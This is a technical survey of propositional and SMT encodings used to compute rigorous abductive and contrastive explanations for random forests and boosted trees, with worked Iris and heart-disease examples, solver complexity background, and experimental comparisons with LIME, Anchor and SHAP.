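# Propositional encodings of random forests and boosted trees for explaining their decisions

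## What a tree ensemble computes and what explains one of its decisions

Random forests and boosted trees are machine-learning models that classify an input by adding up the results of many decision trees. In a random forest, each tree votes for a class, while in a boosted model, each tree adds a number to the score of one class. Both suit tabular data such as medical records or loan applications. *Rigorous Explanations for Tree Ensembles* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2026) reports that they often outperform deep neural networks on such data. A person can read one small tree, but reading a hundred at once is much harder, and the reason for any single prediction lies in how their outputs combine.

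The best-known explanation tools, including LIME, SHAP and Anchor, treat the model as a black box and rely on sampling or approximation. They report which features seem to matter near the given input, with no guarantee that the report is true of the model. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) mentions an explanation that fits a declined loan application and an approved one equally well.

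Since 2019, researchers in automated reasoning have instead translated the whole ensemble into a logical formula and passed it to a solver, a program that either finds values satisfying the formula or proves that none exist. The solver can then prove, for example, that two of a patient's forty recorded values force the prediction, whatever the other thirty-eight are. The proof covers only the model's behavior and doesn't show that the prediction is correct for the patient.

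### Trees, votes and scores

The features are numbered 1 to m, and each has its own domain of possible values. The feature space is the set of all combinations of those values. A classifier is a function κ that assigns one class to every point x in the feature space. An instance is a point v together with the class c = κ(v) that κ predicts for it.

A decision tree computes such a function by a sequence of tests. Each internal node tests one feature ("petal length below 2.45?"), each branch corresponds to an outcome, and each leaf holds an output. Every input satisfies the tests along exactly one path from the root to a leaf. An ensemble has n such trees, and Izza and colleagues describe all the common kinds in one scheme. Each leaf has a class and a weight. For an input x, the total W(c, x) of a class c is the sum of the weights of those leaves that x reaches and whose class is c:

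W(c, x) = Σ (weight of the leaf reached in tree t), over all trees t whose reached leaf has class c

κ(x) = the class c with the largest W(c, x)

What separates the kinds of ensemble is where the weights come from.

In a majority-vote forest, which is how Leo Breiman defined a random forest in 2001, each tree adds one vote of weight 1 to the class it predicts. Izza and colleagues illustrate this with three small trees trained on Iris, a standard dataset of flower measurements from three species. For a flower with sepal length 6.0, sepal width 3.5, petal length 1.4 and petal width 0.2, two trees vote for setosa and one for versicolor, so the forest predicts setosa.

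A weighted-vote forest, the version used in the Python library scikit-learn, keeps more information from each tree. Each leaf stores an estimated probability for every class, and the forest averages these probabilities over the trees. For a flower measuring 5.1, 2.75, 1.4 and 0.8, the three trees give versicolor probabilities of 0.615, 1.0 and 0.904. These sum to 2.519, compared with 0.307 for setosa and 0.171 for virginica. Dividing each sum by the number of trees gives the averages and does not change the order of the classes. To fit this forest into the common scheme, one copies each tree once per class and stores only that class's probabilities in the copy.

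Boosted trees have real-valued scores, which may be negative. The training algorithm builds the trees in sequence, each compensating for the errors of the earlier ones, and assigns every tree to a single class in advance. In the small Iris model that Izza and colleagues trained with XGBoost, a popular boosting program, each species has two trees, whose scores are added. A flower measuring 5.1, 3.5, 1.4 and 0.2 receives 0.42762 + 0.29522 = 0.72284 for setosa, −0.40355 for versicolor and −0.41645 for virginica. The model predicts setosa because it has the highest total.

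Tree ensembles need a rule for breaking ties, especially under majority voting, where the totals are small whole numbers. *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2021) picks the lexicographically smallest of the tied classes. This rule is part of the function κ, so it affects explanations. A class earlier in the order can overturn a prediction by tying with the predicted class, while a later class needs at least one more vote than the predicted class. The general definition of Izza and colleagues takes the largest total and has no rule for ties, which are much less likely among sums of long decimals.

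Both the tie rule and the choice of voting scheme can decide a prediction. Consider a flower with sepal length 5.0, sepal width 3.0, petal length 4.5 and petal width 1.7 in the same three-tree Iris forest. The first tree votes setosa, the second versicolor and the third virginica. Under majority voting the three classes tie, and the lexicographic rule picks setosa. Under weighted voting the leaves give setosa 1.0, versicolor 1.0 + 0.05 = 1.05 and virginica 0.95, so the forest predicts versicolor. An explanation computed under one voting scheme is therefore not guaranteed to hold under the other. This is why Izza and Marques-Silva, whose method assumes majority voting, had to override scikit-learn's prediction rule before running their experiments.

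Majority-vote forests are nevertheless easy to translate into the other two models, though this works in only one direction. Any majority-vote forest becomes a weighted-vote forest if each leaf gives probability 1 to its class and 0 to the others. It becomes a boosted model if each tree is copied once per class, with the copy for a given class scoring 1 on the leaves that vote for that class and 0 on the rest. Izza and colleagues turn their three-tree forest into nine boosted trees this way. The new model makes the same predictions and is at most polynomially larger.

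### Sets of features that force or release a prediction

An explanation in this literature is a set of features. Fix the features in the set to their values in the instance and let every other feature range over its whole domain. If the prediction stays c throughout, the set is a weak abductive explanation. In symbols, a set X of features is a weak abductive explanation for the instance (v, c) if

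for all x in the feature space: [xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in X] → κ(x) = c

The set of all features always qualifies as a weak abductive explanation, but it is uninformative. An abductive explanation (AXp) is a weak abductive explanation X whose proper subsets all fail the condition. Other papers call an AXp a "sufficient reason" or a "PI-explanation". "PI" stands for "prime implicant", the concept in logic to which such sets correspond.

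If petal length is fixed at 1.4 in the small boosted model above and the other measurements vary, setosa's score stays at 0.72284 because both of its trees test only petal length. Versicolor's score can reach at most 0.36131 + 0.27994 = 0.64125, and virginica's stays at −0.41645. Every flower with that petal length is therefore predicted to be setosa, so {petal length} is an AXp. Raising petal length to 3 with everything else unchanged gives versicolor a higher score than setosa. No set without petal length can therefore guarantee the prediction, which makes {petal length} the only AXp.

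Even for a single tree, an AXp can be shorter than the path. Marques-Silva discusses a tic-tac-toe decision tree with a path that tests five squares, so reading the explanation off the path would give five conditions. The only AXp contains two of those squares, the bottom-right and the top-right. When both hold an x, the tree's output is the same for all eight settings of the other three.

A contrastive explanation, or CXp, runs the other way. It is a minimal set of features that can change the prediction if they are allowed to change, while all the others keep their values. Formally, a set Y is a weak contrastive explanation if

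there is an x in the feature space with: [xᵢ = vᵢ for every i not in Y] and κ(x) ≠ c

and a CXp if no proper subset of Y satisfies this as well. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, tie the two notions to two everyday questions. An AXp answers "Why did I get the loan?", a CXp answers "Why didn't I?", since it names what would have to be different.

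Both definitions cover every combination of values in the feature space, including combinations that no real flower or patient has. An AXp may therefore contain a feature that is needed only to exclude impossible cases, and a CXp may point to a change that nobody could make.

### A forest of three trees

Izza and Marques-Silva introduce their method with a toy random forest that predicts whether a patient has heart disease from four features: blocked arteries, good blood circulation, chest pain and weight. The first three are 0 or 1.

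- Tree 1 votes Yes if the patient has both blocked arteries and chest pain, and No otherwise.
- Tree 2 votes Yes if circulation is not good and weight is above 75, and No otherwise.
- Tree 3 looks at circulation first. If circulation is good, it votes Yes exactly when the arteries are blocked. If not, it votes Yes exactly when there is chest pain.

The instance is (1, 0, 1, 70), a patient with blocked arteries, poor circulation, chest pain and weight 70. Tree 1 votes Yes. Tree 2 votes No, because 70 is not above 75. In Tree 3, the instance follows the poor-circulation branch, and the tree votes Yes because the patient has chest pain. The forest predicts Yes by two votes to one.

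Unblocking the arteries alone switches tree 1 to No. Tree 2 already votes No, so the prediction becomes No. Removing the chest pain alone switches trees 1 and 3 to No, so all three trees vote No. Hence {blocked arteries} and {chest pain} are both CXps. Changing circulation alone leaves the votes unchanged, because tree 3 then tests the arteries, which are blocked. Raising the weight alone switches tree 2 to Yes, which makes the vote unanimous. Changing circulation and weight together also leaves the prediction at Yes, because with blocked arteries and chest pain, tree 1 votes Yes and tree 3 votes Yes on either branch. There are therefore no other CXps.

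The same argument shows that {blocked arteries, chest pain} guarantees the prediction. Freeing either feature lets the prediction change, so this set is an AXp, and it is the only one.

The AXp is made up of one element from each CXp, which follows from a general result. A hitting set of a family of sets shares at least one element with each of them, and it is minimal if removing any element would stop it from being a hitting set. Ignatiev and colleagues proved that, for any instance, the AXps are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the CXps, and vice versa. They derived this from a result that Raymond Reiter published in 1987 on diagnosing faulty systems.

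The direct proof starts from the two definitions, which imply that Y is a weak CXp exactly when the features outside Y do not guarantee the prediction. Suppose some weak AXp X shared no feature with some CXp Y. Then the features outside Y would include X and so would guarantee the prediction, which contradicts Y being a CXp. Every weak AXp therefore hits every CXp. Conversely, suppose X hits every CXp but does not guarantee the prediction. Then the features outside X form a weak CXp, which contains a CXp that X does not hit, a contradiction. So the weak AXps are the hitting sets of the CXps, and the AXps are the minimal ones. Swapping the roles of AXps and CXps proves the other half.

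A feature therefore occurs in some AXp if and only if it occurs in some CXp, so checking all explanations of either kind is enough to show that weight plays no part in the decision above. An algorithm that has listed all explanations of one kind can also compute the other kind from that list. The difficulty of listing them depends on the model. For a single decision tree over Boolean features, *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) gives a method that finds every CXp in polynomial time.

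### Solvers and complexity classes

With four features, one can check every case by hand, but real models need a solver. Work on tree ensembles uses three kinds of solver.

SAT, or Boolean satisfiability, is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes a formula true. Solvers take the formula as a conjunction of clauses, where a clause is a disjunction of variables and negated variables. Marques-Silva reports that modern solvers routinely decide formulas with millions of variables and tens of millions of clauses. In MaxSAT, some clauses are hard and must hold, while others are soft and have weights. The solver looks for an assignment that satisfies every hard clause and maximizes the total weight of the soft clauses it satisfies. SMT, or satisfiability modulo theories, extends SAT with other kinds of statement, such as linear equations and inequalities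 over real numbers, so it is a natural way to express the summed scores of boosted trees.

All three can answer the question on which everything else rests: does any input that agrees with the fixed features get a different prediction? This is the entailment check. For a set X of fixed features the solver receives

[xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in X] and Enc(κ(x) ≠ c)

where Enc stands for an encoding of the trees, the vote or score count and the demand that class c lose. If the solver finds a solution, that solution is a counterexample, a concrete input with the same values on X and another class. If the formula is unsatisfiable, X is a weak AXp. With the encoding as the hard part and the conditions xᵢ = vᵢ as removable parts, an AXp is a minimal set of removable parts that makes the whole inconsistent. A CXp is a minimal set whose removal restores consistency. Solver developers had studied both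 tasks for years, so their algorithms were ready for use.

The complexity class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm can solve in time polynomial in the size of the input. NP contains those for which every yes answer has a certificate that a program can check in polynomial time. One problem in NP is whether the prediction can change while these features stay fixed, and its certificate is a counterexample. SAT is NP-complete, meaning that it belongs to NP and every other problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time.

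A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has a certificate that can be checked quickly. Deciding whether a set of features guarantees the prediction is in coNP, since one counterexample shows that it does not. A problem is in D^P if it asks whether an NP condition and a coNP condition both hold. Deciding whether a set of features is an AXp is such a problem. The set must guarantee the prediction, which is the coNP condition, and for each feature in the set, there must be a counterexample once that feature is free, which is the NP condition.

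Problems at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy have two alternating quantifiers, as in "there is a choice such that for all responses some condition holds". An instance has an abductive explanation with at most k features if there is a set of at most k features such that all inputs that match the instance on them get class c, so deciding whether one exists is a problem of this form. A single SAT call handles one kind of quantifier, so these problems generally need many calls or a different kind of solver.

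The entailment check is computationally hard for tree ensembles in the worst case. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), observes that SAT solvers could work well on the problems people care about even if P ≠ NP, which remained unproved in December 2026. Only measurement can show how well they work on forests.

### Deleting features one at a time

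The standard way to find an AXp needs only the entailment check. It starts with all features fixed and goes through them in some order, freeing each one and running the check on the features that remain fixed. If a counterexample exists, it fixes the feature again; otherwise the feature stays free. The features still fixed at the end form an AXp.

On the heart-disease instance (1, 0, 1, 70), in the order 1 to 4, the run looks like this.

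| Feature freed | Features still fixed | Can the prediction become No? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, blocked arteries | 2, 3, 4 | Yes: without blocked arteries, trees 1 and 2 vote No | Keep |
| 2, good circulation | 1, 3, 4 | No: trees 1 and 3 vote Yes either way | Drop |
| 3, chest pain | 1, 4 | Yes: without chest pain, trees 1 and 2 vote No | Keep |
| 4, weight | 1, 3 | No: trees 1 and 3 vote Yes at any weight | Drop |

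Finding the explanation {blocked arteries, chest pain} takes four calls, one for each feature. In general, m features take m calls. The 32 datasets on which Izza and Marques-Silva tested their method have between 4 and 64 features, so a single explanation takes at most 64 calls.

One pass is enough because guarantees are monotone, meaning that fixing more features never breaks one. So if a set of fixed features does not guarantee the prediction, none of its subsets do. The algorithm decided to keep blocked arteries while features 2, 3 and 4 were fixed, and later released features 2 and 4. The counterexample behind that decision matches the patient on all three features. It therefore still matches on feature 3, the only one of them fixed at the end, and remains a counterexample. Monotonicity is also why a test for minimality only has to try removing single features, rather than checking the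 exponentially many smaller subsets.

The same loop run in reverse finds a CXp. It starts with all features free and fixes them one by one, leaving a feature fixed only if the prediction can still change. The features that remain free form the CXp. In the heart-disease example, processing the features in order from 1 to 4 gives {chest pain}. If chest pain comes first instead, the algorithm fixes it and ends with {blocked arteries}.

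The order can also matter for AXps, and a minimal AXp need not be the smallest. If the same patient weighs 80 instead of 70, tree 2 also votes Yes and the forest is unanimous. Blocked arteries and chest pain still suffice, because they make trees 1 and 3 vote Yes. Poor circulation, chest pain and weight 80 also suffice, because they make trees 2 and 3 vote Yes, and no two of these three features are enough. The instance therefore has two AXps, one with two features and one with three.

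In the order 1 to 4, the deletion algorithm first frees blocked arteries and finds no counterexample, because trees 2 and 3 still form a majority without it. It removes that feature permanently, which makes each of the remaining three necessary, so it returns the larger explanation. In the order 4 to 1, it drops weight first and ends with {blocked arteries, chest pain}. Both explanations are minimal by the definition, because no feature can be removed from either set. The algorithm never reverses a deletion to check whether a different early choice would have allowed more deletions later. Other procedures for the same task, such as QuickXplain and Progression, can use fewer solver calls, but they also return a minimal set that may not be the smallest.

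Marques-Silva describes another algorithm, based on the duality with CXps, for finding a smallest AXp. It keeps a list of sets that every explanation must hit, meaning share a feature with. At each step it takes a smallest hitting set of the list as its candidate and runs the entailment check on it. If the check finds a counterexample, the algorithm adds the set of features on which the counterexample differs from the instance. For the patient weighing 80, the list and the candidate both start empty. A counterexample without chest pain adds {3}, which makes {3} the next candidate. A counterexample with good circulation and no blocked arteries then adds {1, 2}. Suppose the algorithm tries {2, 3} next. A counterexample without blocked arteries and with a weight of 70 adds {1, 4}. The only smallest set that hits {3}, {1, 2} and {1, 4} is {1, 3}, and the fourth check finds no counterexample to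 it. No smaller explanation exists, because every explanation must hit all the sets on the list.

The number of rounds can grow quickly on larger models, and each round includes a minimum-hitting-set problem, which is NP-hard. According to *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023), MaxSAT and integer-programming solvers can handle that step in practice, and finding a smallest explanation through contrastive examples is often more efficient than searching for one directly.

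## 2019–2020: Boosted trees as arithmetic constraints for SMT solvers

The deletion algorithm works for any model whose entailment check a solver can run, so the remaining task is to write the model as a formula. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, July 2019) encodes boosted trees as an SMT formula.

Shortly before, in June 2019, Einziger, Goldstein and colleagues had published a similar SMT encoding for another purpose in *Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models*. Their tool, VeriGB, checks whether small changes to an input can alter the prediction. Since every feature must stay close to its original value, VeriGB can discard all leaves that are too far away before it calls the solver. This pruning removes fewer leaves in an explanation query. The fixed features keep their exact values, but the free ones can take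 any value in their domains, and the deletion algorithm frees more features as it runs.

### The constraints

The encoding of Ignatiev and colleagues has a Boolean variable for each split condition in the ensemble, such as [petal length < 2.45]. Trees that test the same threshold share the variable. There is also a real variable rₜ for the score of each tree t, and a real variable vⱼ for the total of each class j. Each path from a root to a leaf becomes an implication:

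(all conditions along the path) → rₜ = score at the leaf

In the six-tree Iris model from the previous section, tree 1 belongs to setosa and has two paths (¬ means "not"):

[petal length < 2.45] → r₁ = 0.42762

¬[petal length < 2.45] → r₁ = −0.21853

Tree 2 belongs to versicolor and has four (∧ means "and"):

[sepal width < 2.95] ∧ [petal width < 1.7] → r₂ = 0.36131

[sepal width < 2.95] ∧ ¬[petal width < 1.7] → r₂ = −0.18947

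¬[sepal width < 2.95] ∧ [petal length < 3] → r₂ = −0.21356

¬[sepal width < 2.95] ∧ ¬[petal length < 3] → r₂ = −0.03830

The other four trees follow the same pattern. Tree 4, the second one for setosa, repeats the test of tree 1 with scores 0.29522 and −0.19674. One equation per class adds up the scores:

v₁ = r₁ + r₄, v₂ = r₂ + r₅, v₃ = r₃ + r₆

The model predicts setosa when v₁ is larger than both v₂ and v₃. To search for a counterexample, the solver receives the opposite condition:

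v₂ ≥ v₁ or v₃ ≥ v₁

If only petal length is free in the earlier flower measuring 5.1, 3.5, 1.4 and 0.2, the solver can set petal length to 3. This gives r₁ = −0.21853 and r₄ = −0.19674, so v₁ = −0.41527. Versicolor's two trees then give −0.03830 and −0.02829, so v₂ = −0.06659. The first inequality therefore holds, and the flower with petal length 3 is a counterexample.

A tie counts as a counterexample here. If the real model broke that tie in favor of setosa, the explanation might include an unnecessary feature, but its guarantee would still hold.

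The Boolean variables must also be consistent with one another, since any petal length below 2.45 is also below 3. Ignatiev and colleagues tie each variable to the numerical condition it stands for, so the arithmetic part of the solver rejects contradictory combinations. A categorical feature gets one Boolean variable per value, with a constraint that exactly one of them is true.

### Testing the explanations of LIME, Anchor and SHAP

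Ignatiev and colleagues first used the encoding to examine the output of heuristic explainers. Their program, XPlainer, performs three operations on a set of features that another tool has proposed:

- *Validation* is a single entailment check. If it fails, the solver returns a counterexample.
- *Repair* applies when validation fails. It runs the deletion algorithm on the whole instance but tries to remove the features outside the proposed set first, so as to keep as much of the proposal as it can.
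- *Refinement* applies when validation succeeds. It runs the deletion algorithm on the proposed set alone and removes whatever is unnecessary.

Repair needs only one entailment check per feature, but it does not always find the closest correct explanation. Finding the closest one is harder, and in several settings the problem belongs to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

A small model for the Zoo dataset, which lists the traits of animals, illustrates the process. The model has seven classes with one tree each, and every tree makes a single test. It classifies the pit viper as a reptile, and Anchor's explanation is that the animal has no hair, milk, teeth or fins. The toad, also in the dataset, meets all four conditions, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. None of the seven trees tests hair or teeth, so those two conditions could not have affected the classification.

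XPlainer's repair keeps "no milk" and "no fins" and adds "no feathers", "backbone", "no legs" and "tail". With these six values fixed, the highest score of any class other than reptile is −0.0537, for mammal. The reptile tree tests only whether the animal is venomous, and gives 0.0290 if it is and −0.0445 if it isn't. Reptile scores highest in both cases, so the explanation can leave out venom.

For the full experiment, Ignatiev and colleagues chose five datasets, three of which Anchor's developers had used to show its advantages over LIME. *Adult* concerns whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, *lending* whether a loan turns out badly, and *recidivism* whether people released from North Carolina prisons reoffended. *Compas* contains data on criminal defendants and *german* on credit applicants. They trained an XGBoost model on 80% of each dataset, with 50 trees per class and a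 depth of 3, and explained every distinct instance. LIME requires the user to set the number of features it returns, so they used the size of an AXp that XPlainer had found for the same instance.

*Towards Trustable Explainable AI* (Ignatiev, 2020) summarized the experiment and added SHAP. Each pair in the table gives the percentage of explanations that were wrong, then the percentage that were valid but contained unnecessary features. The rest were valid and minimal.

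| Dataset | Distinct instances | LIME | Anchor | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 5,579 | 61.3 / 7.9 | 80.5 / 1.6 | 70.7 / 10.2 |
| lending | 4,414 | 24.0 / 0.4 | 3.0 / 0.0 | 17.0 / 2.5 |
| recidivism | 3,696 | 94.1 / 4.6 | 99.4 / 0.4 | 85.9 / 7.9 |
| compas | 778 | 71.9 / 20.6 | 84.4 / 1.7 | 60.4 / 27.8 |
| german | 1,000 | 85.3 / 14.6 | 99.7 / 0.2 | 63.0 / 37.0 |

Anchor's explanations mostly fail because they are too short. On *german*, they average 2.2 features, while XPlainer's AXps average 9.0 and the smallest possible AXps average 6.3. On *lending*, where Anchor did well, AXps average only 1.4 features and Anchor's explanations average 1.3. LIME was given a workable explanation size in advance, so its errors come instead from picking features that did not force the prediction.

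In this table, an explanation is "wrong" if at least one point in the feature space matches it and gets a different class. That point may describe a person who could not exist, and millions of other matching points may keep the prediction. None of the three tools guarantees that no such point exists, although Anchor estimates its precision, the share of matching inputs that keep the prediction. The table therefore shows how often it would be a mistake to read their output as a rule, but not how often that rule would mislead someone in practice. Counterexamples can be ordinary cases, as the toad shows, but the percentages do not separate these from impossible ones.

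Ignatiev reports a direct check of Anchor's precision estimates on binarized neural networks, whose weights and activations take only two values. The researchers took explanations with an estimated precision of about 0.99 and measured their precision with a solver that approximately counts the solutions of a formula. Over the whole feature space, the average precision was 0.67 on *adult*, 0.75 on *recidivism* and 0.87 on *lending*. Within a neighborhood of each instance, it was 0.81, 0.80 and 0.92. The solver has a loose worst-case error bound, though its errors in practice tend to be far smaller. It also gives every combination of values equal weight, however unlikely. The check is still a fairer criticism of Anchor than the table, because it allows for exceptions and the second set of figures stays close to the instance. But it used a different type of model, so it doesn't show how far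 off Anchor was on the boosted trees.

### Why long sums slow the solver

The formulas are compact, but the sums make them hard to solve. In an SMT solver, a SAT solver chooses truth values for the Boolean variables, and an arithmetic procedure checks whether the resulting numbers are consistent. Until those choices complete a path in tree t, rₜ is unbounded, and so is any sum that includes it. The arithmetic procedure therefore cannot reject v₂ ≥ v₁ until every tree of both classes has reached a leaf. Each rejection rules out a combination of leaf scores, but with 50 trees per class and up to eight leaves per tree, a great many similar combinations may remain. Each additional class adds another sum and another inequality.

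*Using MaxSAT for Efficient Explanations of Tree Ensembles* (Ignatiev, Izza and colleagues, 2022) identifies these large linear constraints as a bottleneck and replaces them with MaxSAT objectives. In its tests on 21 datasets, the SMT encoding took 16.7 seconds per explanation on average and nearly 25 minutes in the worst case.

The 2019 measurements looked better because the problems were smaller. On four of the five datasets, validating an explanation took at most 0.17 seconds on average, and repairing one took at most 0.41 seconds. On *german*, which has the most features (21), validation averaged 1.33 seconds and repair averaged 8.26 seconds, while finding a smallest explanation took 63 seconds.

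Ignatiev concluded in 2020 that abductive reasoning could handle boosted trees of practical size but only modestly sized neural networks. The 2019 paper more cautiously recommends XPlainer for small to medium models. Ignatiev's conclusion has some support, since using more or deeper trees did not noticeably improve accuracy on these five datasets. But the evidence covers only tables with at most 21 columns, and the running times on *german* suggest that difficulty rises quickly beyond that.

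The same approach works for random forests. Izza and colleagues describe a version in which each path implies a class instead of a score, and only counting the votes requires arithmetic. It performed about as well as the encoding for boosted trees.

### Explanations that also guarantee confidence

The SMT encoding remains in use where the score itself matters. An AXp guarantees the class, but that class may win by only a tiny margin on some of the inputs the AXp covers. In *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (June 2026), Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha look for sets of features that guarantee both the class and a minimum level of confidence.

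Their method is for models with two classes, +1 and −1. XGBoost needs only one total in this case, the sum of all tree scores plus a constant learned in training. If the total S(x) is at least 0, the prediction is +1, and otherwise it is −1. The function 1 / (1 + e^(−S(x))) turns the total into a number between 0 and 1, which serves as the model's confidence in class +1. Chagas and colleagues define the minimum confidence threshold (MCT) of a set E of features as the weakest total among all inputs that match the instance on E:

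MCT(E) = the smallest such S(x), if the prediction is +1

MCT(E) = the largest such S(x), if the prediction is −1

One example is a model with two trees that separates setosa (−1) from other irises (+1). A petal width of 1.9 alone guarantees a prediction of setosa. The second tree then always gives −2, while the first gives −3 or −1 depending on petal length, so the total is −5 or −3. The MCT is −3, which corresponds to a confidence of at least 95.26% in setosa.

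A confidence-aware explanation is a minimal set of features whose MCT meets a threshold τ that the user chooses. For class +1 the MCT must be at least τ, and for class −1 at most τ. The threshold can't be stricter than the instance's own score, because the instance is one of the inputs the explanation covers. The set may include features that are needed only to meet the threshold, so in general it is a weak abductive explanation of the class.

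To compute one, Chagas and colleagues keep the path constraints and the deletion algorithm but replace the yes-or-no check with an optimization query. For a prediction of +1, the solver Z3 finds the smallest possible total given the features that remain fixed, and the algorithm drops a feature only if this minimum is still at least τ. A single pass is still enough because fixing more features never lowers this minimum.

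They tested the method on four datasets from the public Penn Machine Learning Benchmarks: MAGIC, Adult, Mushroom and Spambase. For each class, they explained 100 random instances, with thresholds at 25%, 50% and 75% of the instance's score. The averages for class +1 were as follows.

| Dataset (features) | Confidence in the instance | Guaranteed by an AXp | AXp size | Guaranteed at the 75% threshold | Size at 75% |
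|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC (10) | 0.84 | 0.59 | 3.52 | 0.81 | 5.29 |
| Adult (14) | 0.87 | 0.58 | 4.86 | 0.84 | 6.69 |
| Mushroom (22) | 0.99 | 0.62 | 3.30 | 0.99 | 8.03 |
| Spambase (57) | 0.92 | 0.52 | 13.25 | 0.89 | 19.12 |

An ordinary AXp often covers inputs that the model can barely classify. On Spambase, the guarantee averages 0.52, close to chance, although the model's confidence in the instances themselves averages 0.92. The added features lengthen the original AXps by 44% on Spambase and more than double them on Mushroom. Chagas and colleagues call this increase modest, but they measure it against the total number of features, which gives about 10% for Spambase.

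Depending on the dataset and class, between 1% and 34% of the instances had another explanation of the same size with a stronger guarantee. Explanations with stronger guarantees can differ considerably from the original. For one person in Adult whom the model places in class +1 with confidence 0.98, the AXp consists of occupation, age, capital gain, education and relationship, and guarantees only 0.51. At the 50% threshold, the algorithm drops occupation and age and adds capital loss, weekly hours and marital status, which gives six features and a guarantee of 0.89. Because a better explanation may leave out features of the original, the algorithm starts again from the full instance each time instead of extending an existing AXp.

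The guaranteed confidence is computed from the model's own probabilities, so it is only as reliable as they are. Chagas and colleagues give no running times, so it is unclear how much longer the optimization queries take than plain entailment checks. For models with more than two classes, they suggest using the margin between the predicted class and its competitors, but they have not yet tested this.

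## 2021: Majority-vote forests as propositional formulas

The SMT encoding needs arithmetic for the scores of boosted trees, but a majority-vote forest only counts votes, and Boolean logic can express counting. In 2021 Izza and Marques-Silva used this to encode a whole forest as a propositional formula, so an ordinary SAT solver can run the entailment check. Their program, RFxpl, combines this formula with the deletion algorithm.

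### Intervals instead of measurements

A propositional formula contains no numbers, so the encoding must first replace each measurement with the results of its threshold tests. This doesn't change the forest's decisions, because the trees only compare measurements with thresholds. In the three-tree Iris forest, the tests on petal width use the thresholds 0.75, 1.55 and 1.65. Flowers with petal widths of 0.2 and 0.7 get the same result on all three tests. If their other measurements agree, they reach the same leaf in every tree and get the same class.

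The thresholds of a feature therefore cut its domain into intervals, and the forest's prediction is constant on any combination of one interval per feature. Petal width has four intervals in this forest and the other three features have two each, which makes 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 combinations instead of infinitely many possible flowers. Replacing the condition xᵢ = vᵢ with "xᵢ lies in the same interval as vᵢ" does not change the solver's answer, so an AXp covers the whole interval of each value it contains. For example, an AXp that contains a petal width of 0.2 also holds for every other petal width below 0.75.

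The encoding needs two kinds of Boolean variable for each numerical feature. Suppose the thresholds of feature i, in increasing order, are s₁ to sₚ. The threshold variable Tₖ is true if xᵢ < sₖ, and the interval variable Zₖ is true if xᵢ lies in the k-th interval. The trees' tests use the threshold variables, while the instance's own value is an interval variable. In the version that Izza and colleagues published in 2026, these constraints link the two:

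Tₖ → Tₖ₊₁, for k from 1 to p − 1

Z₁ ↔ T₁

Zₖ₊₁ ↔ (¬Tₖ ∧ Tₖ₊₁), for k from 1 to p − 1

Zₚ₊₁ ↔ ¬Tₚ

Z₁ ∨ Z₂ ∨ … ∨ Zₚ₊₁

For petal width, the first line becomes T₁ → T₂ and T₂ → T₃. A flower with petal width 0.2 has Z₁ true, which makes all three threshold variables true. Once the deletion algorithm frees petal width, the solver can choose any of the four intervals, but it cannot make the width both below 0.75 and not below 1.55. The last constraint follows from the others. For trees that test xᵢ ≤ s instead of xᵢ < s, as scikit-learn's do, the constraints are the same, but s itself belongs to the lower interval.

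The 2021 paper began with a more direct definition, in which each test is equivalent to a disjunction of all the intervals on its side of the threshold. For a feature with p thresholds, this takes on the order of p² literals (variables or their negations), which is a lot for a real forest. The forest for the *magic* dataset has 9,840 nodes, of which 4,870 are tests, and only 10 features, so a feature may have several hundred thresholds. Izza and Marques-Silva therefore define each test in terms of the next one. "Above s₁" becomes "in the second interval or above s₂", and the number of literals grows only in proportion to p. This form also helps the solver with propagation, in which it derives the values forced by its earlier choices.

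A yes-or-no feature or a numerical feature with a single threshold needs only one variable. As in the SMT encoding, a categorical feature has one variable per value, and a test such as "color is red or blue" is equivalent to the disjunction of the variables for red and blue.

### Paths and votes

For each tree t and class k there is a variable Vₜₖ, which means that tree t votes for class k. Every path from the root to a leaf becomes an implication, as in the SMT encoding, but with a vote on the right instead of a score:

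(all conditions along the path) → Vₜₖ

For example, the first tree of the Iris forest votes versicolor if sepal length is at most 5.55 and sepal width is at most 2.75. Such an implication is a single clause, because "A and B imply V" means the same as "not A, or not B, or V".

A further rule states that each tree casts exactly one vote:

Vₜ₁ ∨ … ∨ Vₜ_K, and at most one of Vₜ₁, …, Vₜ_K is true

The second half of the rule is needed because the path clauses force the vote at the leaf that the input reaches but don't forbid other votes. Without that half, the solver could let a tree vote for both the predicted class and a rival, and report a counterexample that the real forest would classify correctly.

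### When one class beats another

Let j be the predicted class, k a rival and count(k) the number of trees that vote for k. Ties go to the class that comes first in the order, so the rival beats j under one of two conditions:

count(k) ≥ count(j), if k comes before j

count(k) ≥ count(j) + 1, if k comes after j

Both compare two unknown counts, while a cardinality constraint compares one count with a fixed number. Izza and Marques-Silva get around this by counting the trees that do *not* vote for j, of which there are n − count(j). Adding this number to both sides gives

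Σₜ Vₜₖ + Σₜ ¬Vₜⱼ ≥ n, if k comes before j

Σₜ Vₜₖ + Σₜ ¬Vₜⱼ ≥ n + 1, if k comes after j

Each tree contributes 2 to the sum if it votes for k, 0 if it votes for j and 1 if it votes for some other class. In the three-way tie from the Iris forest, the trees vote setosa, versicolor and virginica. For versicolor to beat setosa, which comes first, the sum has to reach 4, but the three trees contribute only 0 + 2 + 1 = 3, so setosa wins. (The 2021 and 2026 papers both print a strict ">" between the two counts in the first case. The bound n next to it is correct and corresponds to "≥".)

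Izza and Marques-Silva turn cardinality constraints into clauses using cardinality networks, a construction that Asín and colleagues studied in 2011. These networks are built from comparators, each of which takes two Boolean variables and returns them with any true one first. Enough comparators in the right arrangement sort the inputs, so the r-th output can be true only if at least r inputs are. Adding a clause that requires the r-th output to be true enforces "at least r". Izza and colleagues also describe a variant that sorts the votes of the two classes separately and compares the two sorted lists position by position.

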